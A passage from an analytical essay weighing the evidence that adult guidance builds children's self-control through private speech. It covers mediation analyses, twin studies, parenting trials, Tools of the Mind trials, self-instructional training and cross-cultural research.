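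Evidence about lasting benefits is thinner. Whedon (*Developmental Changes in Electrophysiology and Speech during Problem-Solving*, 2019) studied 180 children. At three, they worked on a difficult puzzle while their mothers sat nearby but were not allowed to help. A year later, they took tests of inhibitory control. Children who had talked more had poorer inhibitory control at four, but those whose private speech was more "mature" (about the task and accompanying a relevant action) had better control.

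Whedon suggests that some children talk a lot because they are frustrated. A boy who shouts "I hate this one!" and a girl who says "turn it" as she turns the piece each add one to a count of remarks, but only the girl is guiding herself. Temper could also explain part of the result, since an easily angered three-year-old may both complain more and find self-control harder a year later. Whedon, Perry and colleagues (2021) examined the role of anger in *Private speech and the development of self-regulation*.

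Whether self-talk seems to help may also depend on what the child has to control. *Preschoolers' Self-Regulation* recorded 122 children as they matched pictures by a rule, tried to overcome an obstacle, and waited to colour. Self-talk did not significantly predict how well the children regulated themselves. A child waiting to colour may do better by looking away or singing than by giving herself instructions.

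### Is self-talk the route?

Suppose that guidance improves self-talk and that self-talk improves self-control. Guidance could still do most of its work in other ways, for instance by making the child calmer. Researchers call a step that carries an effect from one thing to another a *mediator*, and in the simplest model they calculate its share like this:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of guidance on self-talk × effect of self-talk on self-control)

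The part in brackets is the indirect effect. If, to use invented figures, the total effect is 0.20 and each of the two effects in brackets is also 0.20, the indirect effect is their product, 0.04. Self-talk would then account for a fifth of the total effect.

A convincing test would have to measure guidance first, self-talk later, and self-control later still. If a researcher measured all three at the same time, the results could equally mean that self-controlled children talk to themselves more usefully and so draw better guidance from their parents. The researcher would also need to measure how well the children talked to themselves and controlled themselves at the start, or she might mistake an existing difference between children for an effect of guidance.

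Language ability could also explain why self-talk and self-control go together. Education Week (2014) reports a study by psychologist Isaac Petersen in which children with weaker language used less self-directed speech and did worse on impulse-control tasks. If talkative parents raise children with better language, and these children use more self-talk and have better self-control, self-talk will look like a mediator even if it contributes nothing. Randomly assigning parents to give better guidance would show how guidance affects self-talk, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because children would still differ in self-talk for other reasons that also affect their self-control.

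Finally, the study would need about 250 children to have an 80% chance of detecting both effects in brackets, if each is 0.20. Few studies of private speech have samples close to that size.

Researchers have mostly tested whether guidance works through language ability. In 2002, Susan Landry and colleagues reported that children whose mothers gave them better verbal scaffolding at three had better language and nonverbal problem-solving at four, and that these abilities predicted executive skills at six. In Hammond's study, scaffolding at two was similarly related to executive function at four through the child's verbal ability at three. But scaffolding at three was related to executive function directly, not through language.

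These findings don't count as support for Vygotsky, because language ability isn't private speech. A girl may know hundreds of words and never say "what's next?" to herself. Better language could help her on the tests simply because she understands the instructions. A common test of inhibitory control asks children to say "night" when they see the sun and "day" when they see the moon, and a child who misunderstands the rule will fail however well she controls herself.

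Self-control may also influence language. *The Directionality of the Relationship Between Executive Functions and Language Skills*, a research review, reports that preschoolers with larger gains in inhibitory control also had larger gains in vocabulary over the school year. Among Turkish preschoolers, inhibitory control predicted vocabulary a year later.

Other researchers have tested whether parenting affects later outcomes through executive function. *Do children's executive functions account for associations between early autonomy-supportive parenting and achievement through high school?* (Bindman and colleagues, 2015) found that executive function explained part of the link between autonomy support and later school achievement. *Transactional Linkages Between Parenting Behaviors and Child Executive Functions and Self-Regulation* (Khurana, Leonard and colleagues, 2024) used data from the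 same large American project and found no sign that early parenting improved mothers' ratings of their children's self-control through executive function.

| Study | Starting point | Proposed middle step | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landry and colleagues, 2002 | Verbal scaffolding at 3 | Language and problem-solving at 4 | Executive skills at 6 | Indirect effect |
| Hammond and colleagues, 2012 | Scaffolding at 2 | Verbal ability at 3 | Executive function at 4 | Indirect effect |
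| Bindman and colleagues, 2015 | Autonomy support up to 3 | Executive function before school | School achievement | Partial indirect effect |
| Whedon, 2019 | Maturity of the frontal brain, from electrical recordings | Amount of speech during a puzzle at 3 | Inhibitory control at 4 | Brain measure unrelated to speech |
| Khurana and colleagues, 2024 | Parenting up to 4½ | Executive function at 7 to 10 | Mother-rated self-control at 15 | No indirect effect |

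Only Whedon tested private speech as the middle step, and that study began with the child's brain rather than a parent's guidance. Day, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Private speech moderates the effects of effortful control on emotionality*, instead asked whether private speech changes how strongly self-control affects children's anger and sadness. This treats private speech as a moderator, which strengthens or weakens an effect and need not result from guidance. Day (2014), in *Relations Between Parent Emotion Coaching and Children's Emotionality*, comes closer by studying parents, private speech and self-control together, but emotion coaching helps children with feelings rather than tasks.

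No study seems to have adequately tested the whole chain from adult guidance to self-talk to later self-control. Premise 3, that self-regulatory speech improves self-control, has decent support for planning in the moment but weak support for lasting gains. The claim that guidance improves self-control *because* it improves self-talk rests almost entirely on theory.

### The objection from shared genes

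Guidance and children's executive function might be linked even if guidance had no effect. Parents who plan well and keep their temper may be better at helping with puzzles, and they also pass on their genes. St. John (2018) found that parents with better executive function scaffolded more effectively. This held after allowing for the parents' verbal ability and did not depend on the child's cognitive level, so these parents were not just responding to more capable children.

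Researchers estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of those that vary between people. The simplest estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, is:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

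If identical twins' scores correlated at 0.60 and fraternal twins' at 0.40, heritability would be 40%. Another 20% would reflect whatever else makes twins in the same home alike, including any guidance they share. The remaining 40% would come from experiences they don't share and from measurement error.

Heritability estimates for executive function can be far higher. In 2008, Naomi Friedman and colleagues tested 582 twins in their late teens and found that the ability common to all the tasks was about 99% heritable. Laura Engelhardt and colleagues got a similar result in 2015 with children aged roughly 8 to 15. These results seem to leave almost no room for parental influence.

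These figures are less decisive than they look because they describe a statistical summary of what several tests have in common, which excludes measurement error and whatever is specific to each test. Scores on single tests are much less heritable, and most studies of guidance use single tests or rough averages of a few. The twins were also well past the age at which private speech is most common. In a 2010 study of two-year-old twins, Jeffrey Gagne and Kimberly Saudino found that genes had a more moderate influence on inhibitory control. *Bidirectional Relationship between Positive Parenting Behavior and Children's Self-Regulation* (Wang and Gai, 2024) cites genetic research that attributes most differences in children's effortful control to their environment.

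High heritability also can't show that guidance is unnecessary, because heritability concerns differences between people, and something everyone has can't explain those differences. If all children heard equally good talk, for example, its quality would explain none of the differences in their vocabulary, yet a child who heard no language wouldn't learn to speak. Similarly, children could need adults to develop self-control even if differences between ordinary adults hardly mattered. The twin studies are therefore a bigger problem for the moderate reading of "prerequisite", on which better guidance makes children better at guiding themselves, than for the strong one.

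How much of the link could shared genes explain? If they were the only cause, the correlation between parents' scaffolding and children's executive function would be roughly:

(correlation between parents' executive function and their scaffolding) × (correlation between parents' and children's executive function)

With 0.3 for each, shared genes would produce a correlation of 0.09, less than half of the 0.20 in the meta-analysis. With 0.5 and 0.4, they would produce the full 0.20. Both pairs of figures are invented, but neither is absurd, so the objection is serious but not decisive. Kao and Nayak (2018) accept that shared genes may partly explain why parents and children have similar executive function, but propose that parents also pass some of it on through the quality of their parenting.

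Bernier adjusted for mothers' education, but this solves only a little of this problem, because two mothers with the same degree can differ greatly in how well they plan or keep their patience. Researchers could test the parents' executive function and adjust for that, or study adoptive families, in which the parents who guide the child did not pass on their genes.

Adoption studies show that early care matters. *Longitudinal Influences of DRD4 Polymorphism and Early Maternal Caregiving on Personality Development* describes children from deprived beginnings who had more lasting attention problems if adopted after six months of age than if adopted earlier. Genes alone seem unlikely to explain that difference. But severely deprived children lack far more than scaffolding, so the difference may have other causes.

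### Children shape the guidance they get

Children's self-control, like their self-talk, may affect how adults treat them, including the guidance they get, so Wang and Gai looked for influence in both directions. They tested 84 Chinese children three times at six-month intervals, starting when the children were about three and a half, and gave their parents a questionnaire each time. Positive parenting at the start predicted better inhibitory control six months later (0.21), and better inhibitory control at the start predicted more positive parenting (0.25). Both links nearly disappeared between the second and third tests.

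The later result is hard to interpret because many children were close to the maximum score by the third test, leaving little improvement to detect. Only 84 of the original 320 children completed all three rounds with their parents. But the results from the first six months suggest that children influence their parents as much as their parents influence them. For "structure", which the researchers measured with just three questions, only the child's influence was significant.

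Wang and Gai's method also mixes two kinds of difference. A family that is always calm may have both a supportive mother and a self-controlled child. That is a difference *between* families, and genes or income could explain it. A better question is whether a child does better than usual after her own mother has been more supportive than usual. To answer it, Khurana and colleagues split each score into parts:

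score at a given age = average for all families at that age + this family's lasting difference from the average + this family's deviation at that age

They then used only the deviations to predict later changes. If a mother is always two points more supportive than average, those two points count as part of her family's lasting difference and don't affect the prediction. This also removes many of the effects of shared genes, though not those of genes that start to matter only at a certain age.

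The data came from 1,364 American families. Researchers filmed the mothers with their children at several ages between two and fifteen and rated how they behaved. The table shows how far each behaviour in early childhood predicted the child's results in middle childhood, after adjustments for sex, ethnicity, family income and the mother's depressive symptoms:

| Mother's behaviour up to 4½ | Working memory | Inhibitory control | Self-control, as the mother rated it |
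|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy support | 0.24* | 0.27* | 0.02 |
| Supportive presence (warmth and encouragement) | 0.17* | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Hostility | −0.16 | −0.20* | 0.04 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. Autonomy support has the strongest links, as Khurana and colleagues predicted before the analysis, and these links can't come from lasting differences between families. They therefore support the claim that something about mothers' early behaviour affects executive function better than a simple correlation would. None of the three behaviours in middle childhood predicted any of the three outcomes at 15, which would fit the idea that guidance matters most in an early period.

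Before these adjustments, however, the link between autonomy support and working memory was more than twice as strong, at 0.53. Studies that control only for a child's age may therefore greatly overstate the effect of guidance. The early ratings also came from free play with toys, and a high score for autonomy support at age two meant only that the mother was not intrusive, which is much less than scaffolding.

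Children also affected their mothers, though less consistently. Better inhibitory control in early childhood predicted slightly less hostility later (−0.09), but working memory did not. Children whose mothers rated them as more self-controlled in middle childhood received more warmth at 15. Khurana and colleagues also cite a study of the same families that attributed the link between a mother's sensitivity and her child's problem behaviour from ages 4 to 11 to the child's effect on the mother, not the reverse.

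The last column of the table is the most troubling for Vygotsky's followers, because parenting did not predict changes in behaviour such as keeping one's temper in an argument or responding well to teasing. Such behaviour is closer than a memory test to what most people mean by self-control. Parenting may have failed to predict changes because 78% of the variation in ratings was between families, which left little change within them to explain. A mother's view of her child may also be slow to change. Mothers who gave more autonomy support across the years did tend to have more self-controlled children, but shared genes and lasting differences in temperament could produce that link between families even if guidance had no effect.

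## What experiments show when guidance or self-talk is changed

If chance decides which children get more careful help, shared genes can't explain why those children do better. Researchers can use random assignment to test two of the argument's premises. They can test premise 2, that the quality of adult guidance affects self-regulatory speech, by changing how the father helps with the jigsaw and recording how his daughter talks to herself. They can test premise 3, that the speech improves self-control, by teaching the girl to say "corners first" without involving her father and seeing whether she controls herself better.

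### Coaching parents

Autonomy support has some of the strongest correlations with children's executive function, so it is an obvious thing to test by experiment. In *How Do Parents Affect Preschoolers' Self-Regulation?*, Meuwissen (2017) observed 128 three-year-olds, half with their mothers and half with their fathers. She then randomly assigned the parents to help with a puzzle in either a highly autonomy-supportive or a highly controlling way. Both groups of parents followed their instructions, and the children's behaviour changed during the puzzle, but the instructions made no difference to how the children did when she tested them afterwards. She and Stephanie Carlson apparently published this experiment in 2019.

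The change during the puzzle is hard to attribute to anything the children had learned. A child whose parent keeps taking pieces out of her hand has less chance to show self-control and may well lose interest. Both groups of parents were also following instructions. Without a third group who helped as usual, we can't tell whether support improved the children's behaviour or control made it worse.

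The result afterwards is also weak evidence against Vygotsky, because one puzzle is very little compared with three years of ordinary parenting. With 64 in each group, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, or somewhat higher if the measures taken beforehand predicted later scores. A single session would rarely have an effect that large. Meuwissen studied self-regulation in general, so the experiment doesn't show whether the coached parents' children talked to themselves differently.

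Susan Landry's programme, Playing and Learning Strategies, gives parents much more time. *Interventions that enhance health services for parents and infants*, a systematic review, describes ten weekly home visits of an hour and a half each. The visitor talks with the mother about her child's development, reviews video of them together, and helps her plan how to be more responsive. In 2006, Landry and her colleagues reported a randomised trial with 264 mothers and babies. The comparison group received visits about the babies' development but no coaching. The coached mothers became more responsive, and their babies made faster progress in social, communication and problem-solving skills.

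This trial is much better evidence that responsive care helps children than a correlation would be. But the babies were only about a year old when it ended, too young for private speech, so the coaching must have helped them in some other way. Responsive care may still help children in that same way when they are four.

Coaching reliably changes how parents interact with their children if it teaches responsive caregiving. *Parenting interventions to promote early child development in the first three years*, a 2021 meta-analysis, compares programmes that taught this with programmes that didn't. Those that did improved parent-child interaction by 0.47 standard deviations on average, and the others by only 0.05.

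A newer programme, Partners in Play, comes closer to the test Vygotsky's followers need, because it teaches parents of preschoolers how and when to help a child in situations that test self-control. *Effect of the Partners in Play Intervention* (Day, Paas and colleagues, 2024) reports the first randomised trial, which had only 21 parent-child pairs. A trial that small is unlikely to detect an effect on children of less than about one standard deviation, and studies of ordinary families suggest the effect would be several times smaller than that.

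### Tools of the Mind

Schools can change the guidance that many children receive at once. Elena Bodrova and Deborah Leong based Tools of the Mind, a preschool and kindergarten curriculum, on Vygotsky's theory. *Intervention Implementation of Tools of the Mind for Preschool Children's Executive Functioning* describes scaffolding as the main theme of the curriculum's practices.

Pretend play takes up much of the day. A girl who wants to play a doctor first draws a plan of what the doctor will do, and if she starts playing a fireman instead, the teacher refers her back to the drawing. When children read to each other in pairs, one holds a picture of a mouth and the other a picture of an ear, to remind them whose turn it is to talk. After a few months they no longer need the pictures. In some activities the teacher asks them to say what they are doing as they do it, such as saying "clap" each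 time they clap.

Tools of the Mind changes the adult's guidance and the child's speech together, along with how children play and how much they work with one another, so if it succeeded, we would not know which change was responsible. A failure would be more informative, because the curriculum includes most of what Vygotsky's followers recommend.

The early results for Tools were very good. In 2007, Adele Diamond and her colleagues compared 147 children from low-income families, some taught with Tools and the rest with a new literacy curriculum. On a demanding test of attention, the Tools children got 85% right and the others 50%. One school was so impressed that it left the study and moved all its classes to Tools. A year later, Steven Barnett's group reported that teachers saw fewer behaviour problems among Tools children.

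However, neither team tested the children beforehand, so the Tools children may have been ahead from the start. Accounts of the 2007 study also differ on how children were assigned to groups. Diamond, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Randomized control trial of Tools of the Mind*, write that assignment was random, while Mattera, Rojas and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting EF With Preschool Interventions*, call the study quasi-experimental.

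Five larger preschool trials followed. Christopher Lonigan and Beth Phillips ran one, Douglas Clements and colleagues another, and Pamela Morris and colleagues a third, Head Start CARES. *Achievement and Self-Regulation in Pre-Kindergarten Classrooms* (Farran and Wilson, 2014) and *A Cluster Randomized-Controlled Trial of the Impact of the Tools of the Mind Curriculum* (Solomon, Plamondon and colleagues, 2018) report the other two. Kindergarten children, who are about five, took part in Diamond's 2019 trial and in the one Clancy Blair and Cybele Raver reported in *Closing the Achievement Gap through Modification of Neurocognitive and Neuroendocrine Function* (2014).

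| Trial | Children | Compared with | Self-control and executive function | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond's group, 2007 | 147 in preschool | Literacy curriculum | 85% correct against 50% on a test of attention | No tests beforehand |
| Barnett's group, 2008 | 210 in preschool | Literacy curriculum | Fewer behaviour problems, as teachers rated them | No tests beforehand |
| Lonigan and Phillips | 2,564 in preschool | Usual teaching and a skills curriculum | No gain | Lower reading scores |
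| Clements's group | 837 in preschool | A maths curriculum without the Tools activities | No gain | No gain |
| Head Start CARES | 2,114 in preschool, 678 of them with Tools | Usual teaching | No gain | Better at recognising emotions |
| Farran and Wilson | 877 in preschool | Usual teaching | No gain at first; lower self-regulation in first grade | Lower scores on some reading, maths and spelling tests later |
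| Solomon and colleagues | 256 in daycare | Another play-based curriculum | No overall gain | No overall gain |
| Blair and Raver | 759 in kindergarten | Usual teaching | Faster but no more accurate; better working memory | Maths up by 0.13 standard deviations |
| Diamond and colleagues | 351 in kindergarten | Usual teaching | Better, as teachers reported it | Better reading and writing |

Solomon and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies, of which only the three with favourable results had been published in journals. For several years, anyone who read only the journals would have missed most of the disappointing results, which were in the other four.

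Farran and Wilson's trial is the hardest for supporters of Tools to dismiss. It assigned schools to the curriculum at random, the teachers practised it for a year before any children were tested, and observers found that they taught it fairly faithfully. At the end of preschool, the Tools children did no better than the comparison children on any measure. They did worse in kindergarten on a test of tapping blocks in reverse order, and in first grade on a combined self-regulation score. One weakness is that 88% of families in Tools classrooms agreed to take part, compared with 76% in the other classrooms. If the families who refused had children with more difficulties, the comparison group would look better than it should. That might explain some of the negative results, but it is unlikely to be hiding a large benefit.

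Head Start CARES is the most relevant study for scaffolding because the researchers checked whether the teachers had changed. Teachers who used a shortened version of Tools did scaffold pretend play better than other teachers, but their children's executive function was no better. The tests could probably have detected an improvement, since a different curriculum did produce one. According to Mattera and colleagues, executive function improved in all three trials of Building Blocks that measured it, although Building Blocks is a maths course with no special focus on self-talk.

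Solomon's trial gives some support to Vygotsky's theory. Among children whose parents had rated them as unusually restless or inattentive, those in Tools daycares improved more at a game in which they had to touch their toes when told to touch their head, and vice versa. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 0.85. It was 0.14 for average children and −0.20 for unusually calm ones, neither clearly different from zero.

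But the gain depends on how the game is scored. Under the usual scoring, which gives extra credit for getting it right the first time, the difference for restless children fell to 0.34 and could have been due to chance. The researchers reported 48 tests across two overlapping samples, and the four significant results all came from this game. Observers saw only about half of the core Tools activities in the classrooms, so a fuller version might have done more.

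In the kindergarten trials, the benefits were mostly academic. Blair and Raver found larger effects in high-poverty schools, of 0.43 standard deviations for vocabulary and 0.46 for reasoning. A year later, the whole group's reading advantage had grown from 0.07 to 0.14. In Diamond's 2019 trial, Tools teachers reported that their pupils could work for longer without supervision. These teachers knew which curriculum they were using, had volunteered to try it, and enjoyed their work more than the comparison teachers did, so their reports may be too favourable. Unlike the comparison teachers, they had also started meeting to support one another.

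None of these results settles premise 2. Mattera and colleagues list what researchers measured in six of the preschool trials, and private speech is not listed for any of them. *Effects of prekindergarten curricula*, a later monograph on Farran's trial, comes closest. It examines how much teachers and children talked in class, but most classroom talk is addressed to other people. We therefore can't say whether Tools failed to change how children talked to themselves, which would count against premise 2, or changed it without improving their self-control, which would count against premise 3.

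### Teaching children to talk to themselves

Donald Meichenbaum and Joseph Goodman took the more direct approach in 1971, in *Training impulsive children to talk to themselves*. Their method, self-instructional training, has five steps. Suppose a boy has to find which of six teddy bears is identical to a seventh. He tends to point to the first one that looks right. The words here are invented, but the steps are theirs:

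1. The adult does the task while talking aloud: "I need the one that's exactly the same. Slowly. This bear's ear is different, so it's not him."
2. The boy does the task while the adult tells him what to do.
3. The boy does it again and gives himself the instructions aloud.
4. He whispers them.
5. He works in silence and says them only in his head.

The steps follow Vygotsky's sequence from regulation by others to inner speech, but take four sessions instead of years, and the tasks get harder each session. Meichenbaum and Goodman compared this to learning to drive, when people go through a checklist in their heads and sometimes aloud.

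Their main experiment involved 15 children aged seven to nine from a remedial class. Five received the training, five spent the same amount of time with an adult but weren't trained, and five only took the tests. The trained children improved more than the others on a maze test, the non-verbal part of an intelligence test, and a picture-matching test like the one with the bears. They were still ahead a month later, but their classroom behavior was no better than that of the other children.

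A second experiment, with 15 younger children, is more useful for premise 3. Some only watched an adult search the pictures systematically while talking aloud, and others also practised instructing themselves afterwards. Watching was enough to slow the children down, but only those who also practised the self-talk made fewer mistakes. Both groups had seen the same demonstration, so the practice seems to have helped. But with about five children in a group, an effect usually has to be around two standard deviations to reach significance, and effects that large rarely hold up, as the history of the pyramid experiment shows.

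Many researchers tried the method over the next two decades. In 1989, David Dush and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 48 studies of treatments that change what children with behaviour problems say to themselves. Treated children scored roughly half a standard deviation better than children who got no treatment or a placebo treatment, which means a treated child would outscore an untreated one about 64 times in 100.

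Averages like this one mix different treatments, children and outcomes, and can hide whether what a child has learned transfers to tasks she has not practised. *Self-instruction interventions with non-self-controlled children* describes an experiment with 48 third and fourth graders. One group rehearsed self-instructions written for a particular kind of maths problem, first aloud and then more quietly. These children got better at those problems but showed no significant improvement beyond them.

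It is also unclear whether the self-talk was what helped. Ruvolo, in *The Effect of the Self-Instructional Training Component of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention*, gave 80 impulsive children a treatment with or without self-instruction. Both groups improved on the picture-matching test, and self-instruction gave an advantage only in how the children thought of themselves. Anastopoulos, in *Therapeutic Component Considerations in the Use of Cognitive Self-Instructional Training Programs*, argues that researchers had overlooked step 2, where the adult guides the child aloud. If that step produces most of the improvement, the training is mainly brief other-regulation, and its successes are weak evidence for the effect of self-talk.

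Self-instructional training worked least well for the children who most needed help. In *A Vygotskian critique of self-instructional training*, Diaz and Berk (1995) conclude that it had repeatedly failed to improve self-control or schoolwork in children who were impulsive or had ADHD or learning disabilities. The psychiatric researcher Howard Abikoff had already subtitled a 1991 article on cognitive training for ADHD "Less to it than meets the eye".

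### Diaz and Berk's critique

Rafael Diaz and Laura Berk were both Vygotskians, and they blamed the training rather than the theory. They question four assumptions behind it:

- Children with learning and behaviour problems use too little self-regulatory speech, or use it badly.
- If an adult models such speech, children will produce more of it on their own.
- Speech and action naturally go together.
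- Internalization means saying the same words under one's breath.

In Winsler's 1999 study, at-risk preschoolers who had no training talked to themselves about the task more than other children did. Observations like this fit badly with Ruvolo's reason for recommending self-instruction, which is that private speech does not develop spontaneously in impulsive children. If a child already talks through a puzzle and still grabs the wrong piece, teaching the child to talk more may not help.

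Modelling raises a separate problem, which is whether children still use the self-talk they have copied once the trainer is gone. Harris (1982) traces self-instructional training and related methods partly to behaviour modification, in which a therapist demonstrates a behaviour and the child copies and practises it. A child can learn to say "slowly" this way because the trainer is there and wants to hear it, but may not say it later when doing sums alone. To find out, researchers would have to record the child working alone weeks after the last session.

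A child can say "slowly" while pointing straight at the first bear. In Whedon's study, the self-talk linked to better control later accompanied a relevant action, so training that rewards the words alone could produce the wrong kind of talk.

The last two steps of the training also follow Watson more closely than Vygotsky. The boy says the trainer's sentences aloud, then whispers them, then thinks them. Only the volume changes, whereas Vygotsky expected the wording to change too.

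Diaz and Berk want training to draw on research into the social origins of private speech. On this view, modelled phrases can't replace the joint regulation that normally comes first. The father's hints give his daughter practice in noticing when to ask herself a question, whereas the boy with the bears is given good questions but someone else decides when he should ask them.

This is plausible, but the failures have at least two other explanations. Severe impulsiveness may be hard to treat with any kind of talking, which would make these children a poor test of a theory of private speech. Transfer is also difficult whatever is taught. Mattera and colleagues report that children who practise tests of executive function get better at those tests, with little sign so far that they behave or learn better at school, and a lack of joint regulation seems an unlikely explanation for that result.

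An experiment summarised by Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, supports the transfer explanation. Three impulsive preschoolers went through Meichenbaum and Goodman's steps, but practised on worksheets like those they did in class instead of on test items. Their classroom work improved. The training was otherwise much the same, so making practice resemble the real task may matter more than adding joint regulation, though a study of three children can only suggest this.

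Tools of the Mind is the closest thing to a large test of Diaz and Berk's explanation. The program has adults and children regulate activities together for months, includes self-talk, and gradually withdraws support. If self-instruction failed because it lacked joint regulation, Tools should have worked, but five preschool trials found that it didn't improve executive function. Diaz and Berk could answer that most of these children were not especially impulsive, and that the restless children in Solomon's trial did gain. That gain is too fragile to be strong evidence, but restless children are the right group to study.

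A better test would randomly assign impulsive and typical children to either modelled phrases or an equal amount of joint problem-solving with an adult. If Diaz and Berk are right, joint problem-solving should transfer better in both groups. If impulsive children are hard to treat, neither method should help them much, while typical children might benefit from both.

### Telling children to talk aloud

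Researchers can also ask children to talk while they work, without training them first. Winsler's university reported the best-known figure, that 78% of preschoolers did at least as well on a task when they talked to themselves as when they were silent. The figure is based on *Should I let them talk?*, a 2007 paper by Winsler, Louis Manfra and Rafael Diaz on preschoolers with and without behaviour problems.

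Comparing each child with herself rules out differences in upbringing and vocabulary, but "as well or better" is a generous way to count. If talking made no difference at all, many children would get the same score twice, and the rest would split evenly between doing better and doing worse:

share doing as well or better = share with equal scores + ½ × (share with unequal scores)

If talking had no effect and 56% of the children scored the same both times, the other 44% would be expected to split evenly between better and worse, so 56% + 22% = 78% would do the same or better. That many ties is quite possible on a short task. If only 10% tied, the same figure would mean that 68% did better and 22% did worse, a substantial benefit. The number of ties is needed to tell these two cases apart.

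The results answer the question in the paper's title. Talking aloud didn't hurt most children, so a teacher has little to gain by telling a class of four-year-olds to work in silence. Talking may have hurt some of the 22% who did worse, perhaps because they had moved on to whispering or silent thought and speaking up slowed them down.

Mattera and colleagues describe a small randomised trial of the Second Step curriculum, which teaches preschoolers to use self-talk to remember and follow directions. The children improved on two measures of executive function, but they had also played games designed to exercise it, so the self-talk may have contributed nothing.

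### What this means for premises 2 and 3

Premise 2 has hardly been tested in experiments. In randomised trials, hundreds of parents and teachers have changed how they guide children, but only one experiment covered here changed an adult's help and then counted private speech. In that small study of 22 four-year-olds, children talked to themselves more after working with a collaborative adult. Large trials probably leave private speech out because transcribing and coding it is slow. Researchers could still film a random sample of about a hundred children from each group for ten minutes while they work alone on a puzzle. If the Head Start CARES team had done that, we might now know whether better scaffolding changes how children talk to themselves.

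Premise 3 is better supported, but only for the task the child is doing at the time. Children plan worse when they can't talk to themselves, and children in Meichenbaum and Goodman's second experiment made fewer mistakes after practising self-talk. None of these experiments shows that adding self-talk gives an impulsive child lasting self-control.

Vygotsky's followers can reply that trained phrases were never real self-regulatory speech, so their failure doesn't count against premise 3. They may be right, but they can't judge whether the speech was real by whether it worked, because then no result could count against the premise. They would need to choose the signs of real self-regulatory speech in advance. Reasonable signs would be that the child produces it unprompted when alone, in her own words, and then does what she has told herself to do. If training produced speech like that and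 the children were still no better at controlling themselves, that would be strong evidence against premise 3.

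## Children who receive little adult tutoring

Researchers cannot withhold adult guidance from children for years to see whether they still learn to talk to themselves. To test premise 4, that nothing else can supply what the adult supplies, they have to study children who have already gone without something, and what these children lacked varies widely. A girl in a farming village may never have had an adult sit down and help her with a puzzle, but she hears people talking all day and lives with a family who look after her. A girl in a badly run orphanage may have no adult who knows her well. If the girl in the orphanage grows up with poor self-control, we can infer little about whether the girl in the village needs a tutor.

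In rough terms, the main cases differ like this:

| Children | Teaching by adults | Language they can take in | Steady, responsive care | Older children to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In communities where adults seldom teach | Little | Plenty | Usually | Many |
| Deaf, with parents who don't sign | Some, but often badly adjusted | Little at first | Usually | Some |
| With a history of abuse | Varies | Usually plenty | No | Varies |
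| In large institutions | Little | Some | No | Few |

The first row is the fairest test of the strong reading of "prerequisite" because that reading concerns scaffolding. The children in that row receive little tutoring from adults but otherwise have mostly normal childhoods.

### Learning by watching

In *Learning "From Nobody"*, a 2010 review of ethnographic reports, the anthropologist David Lancy argued that adults in most traditional societies rarely teach young children on purpose. Children watch people work, copy them, play at the same jobs and learn from older children. Many parents in these societies think small children don't yet have the sense to benefit from lessons.

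The psychologist Barbara Rogoff uses the term "guided participation" for the ways adults and children take part in activities together, including when nobody sets out to teach. In 1993, she and her colleagues compared toddlers and their caregivers in four communities. Caregivers in Salt Lake City and a Turkish city often gave the toddlers small lessons. Caregivers in a Mayan town in Guatemala and a village in India did so less, and the toddlers there more often followed several events at once.

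Children can also learn from help meant for someone else. In a 2009 experiment by Maricela Correa-Chávez and Rogoff, an adult showed one child how to make a toy while a brother or sister waited nearby. Among the children who waited, Mayan children whose mothers had little schooling watched more closely than American children and later needed less help to make the toy.

A child who waits while an adult teaches someone else hears instructions that no one has adjusted to her. If a girl overhears her father telling her brother "corners first" and later says it to herself, she has picked up self-regulatory speech without anyone scaffolding her. But the experiment measured toy-making, which a child can learn by watching. To find out whether the watching children also picked up self-regulatory speech, researchers would have to record what those children said to themselves when they worked alone.

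Scaffolding requires an adult to adjust their help to how the child is doing. A mother who lets her daughter squat beside her while she weaves is doing something useful for the girl, but she isn't adjusting her help in this way. Defenders of the strong reading could say that such guided participation is scaffolding too. But if being near busy adults is enough, the prerequisite is much more modest than Vygotsky's followers usually suggest.

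### Appalachian and Saudi children

Direct evidence about private speech outside middle-class Western homes is scarce. In 1984, Laura Berk and R. A. Garvin studied low-income children in the Appalachian region of the eastern United States. *Sociocultural Influences on the Development of Verbal Mediation* (Al-Namlah, Fernyhough and Meins, 2006) reports that adults there talked with children less than in typical Western samples. The children still talked to themselves, but they seemed to internalize this speech late. At age ten, 40% of their private remarks were still clearly audible, whereas a 1968 study of mostly middle-class American children had suggested that private speech is almost completely internalized by that age.

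The Appalachian children's apparent delay may not be real, because Berk and Garvin had no comparison group of their own and relied on other researchers' figures. Winsler cites their study and the much larger American study of 2003 as evidence that internalization takes longer than Vygotsky thought. If so, the Appalachian children may have been developing at an ordinary pace, and the 1968 sample may have been unusually early.

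Al-Namlah and colleagues directly compared 63 Saudi and 58 British children aged four to eight. Each child did four Tower of London puzzles, and the experimenter told them they could talk aloud. The researchers expected no overall difference between the countries because they thought the cultural influences acted in opposite directions. Saudi families might draw children into more conversation with relatives, but other researchers had described Saudi parents as giving orders and expecting obedience.

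The researchers expected Saudi boys to use less self-regulatory speech than the other children. In traditional Saudi families, boys often sit in on the men's discussions but may not join in, while girls talk freely at gatherings of women. If self-regulatory speech depends on taking part in dialogue, the boys should have been at a disadvantage.

The two countries did not differ, and the Saudi boys did not clearly lag behind the Saudi girls. The only clear gap, which nobody had predicted, was that British boys talked to themselves more than British girls. Differences in general talkativeness seem to explain the pattern. Once the researchers adjusted for how much the children talked to the experimenter, boys in both countries used slightly more self-regulatory speech than girls, and the pattern no longer differed between the countries.

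All the children used some self-regulatory speech except seven of the Saudi children and five of the British. This seems to count against the strong reading, since a commanding style of parenting leaves little room for the gradual handover that scaffolding requires. It even raises doubts about the moderate reading, under which the Saudi children's self-talk would have been less useful.

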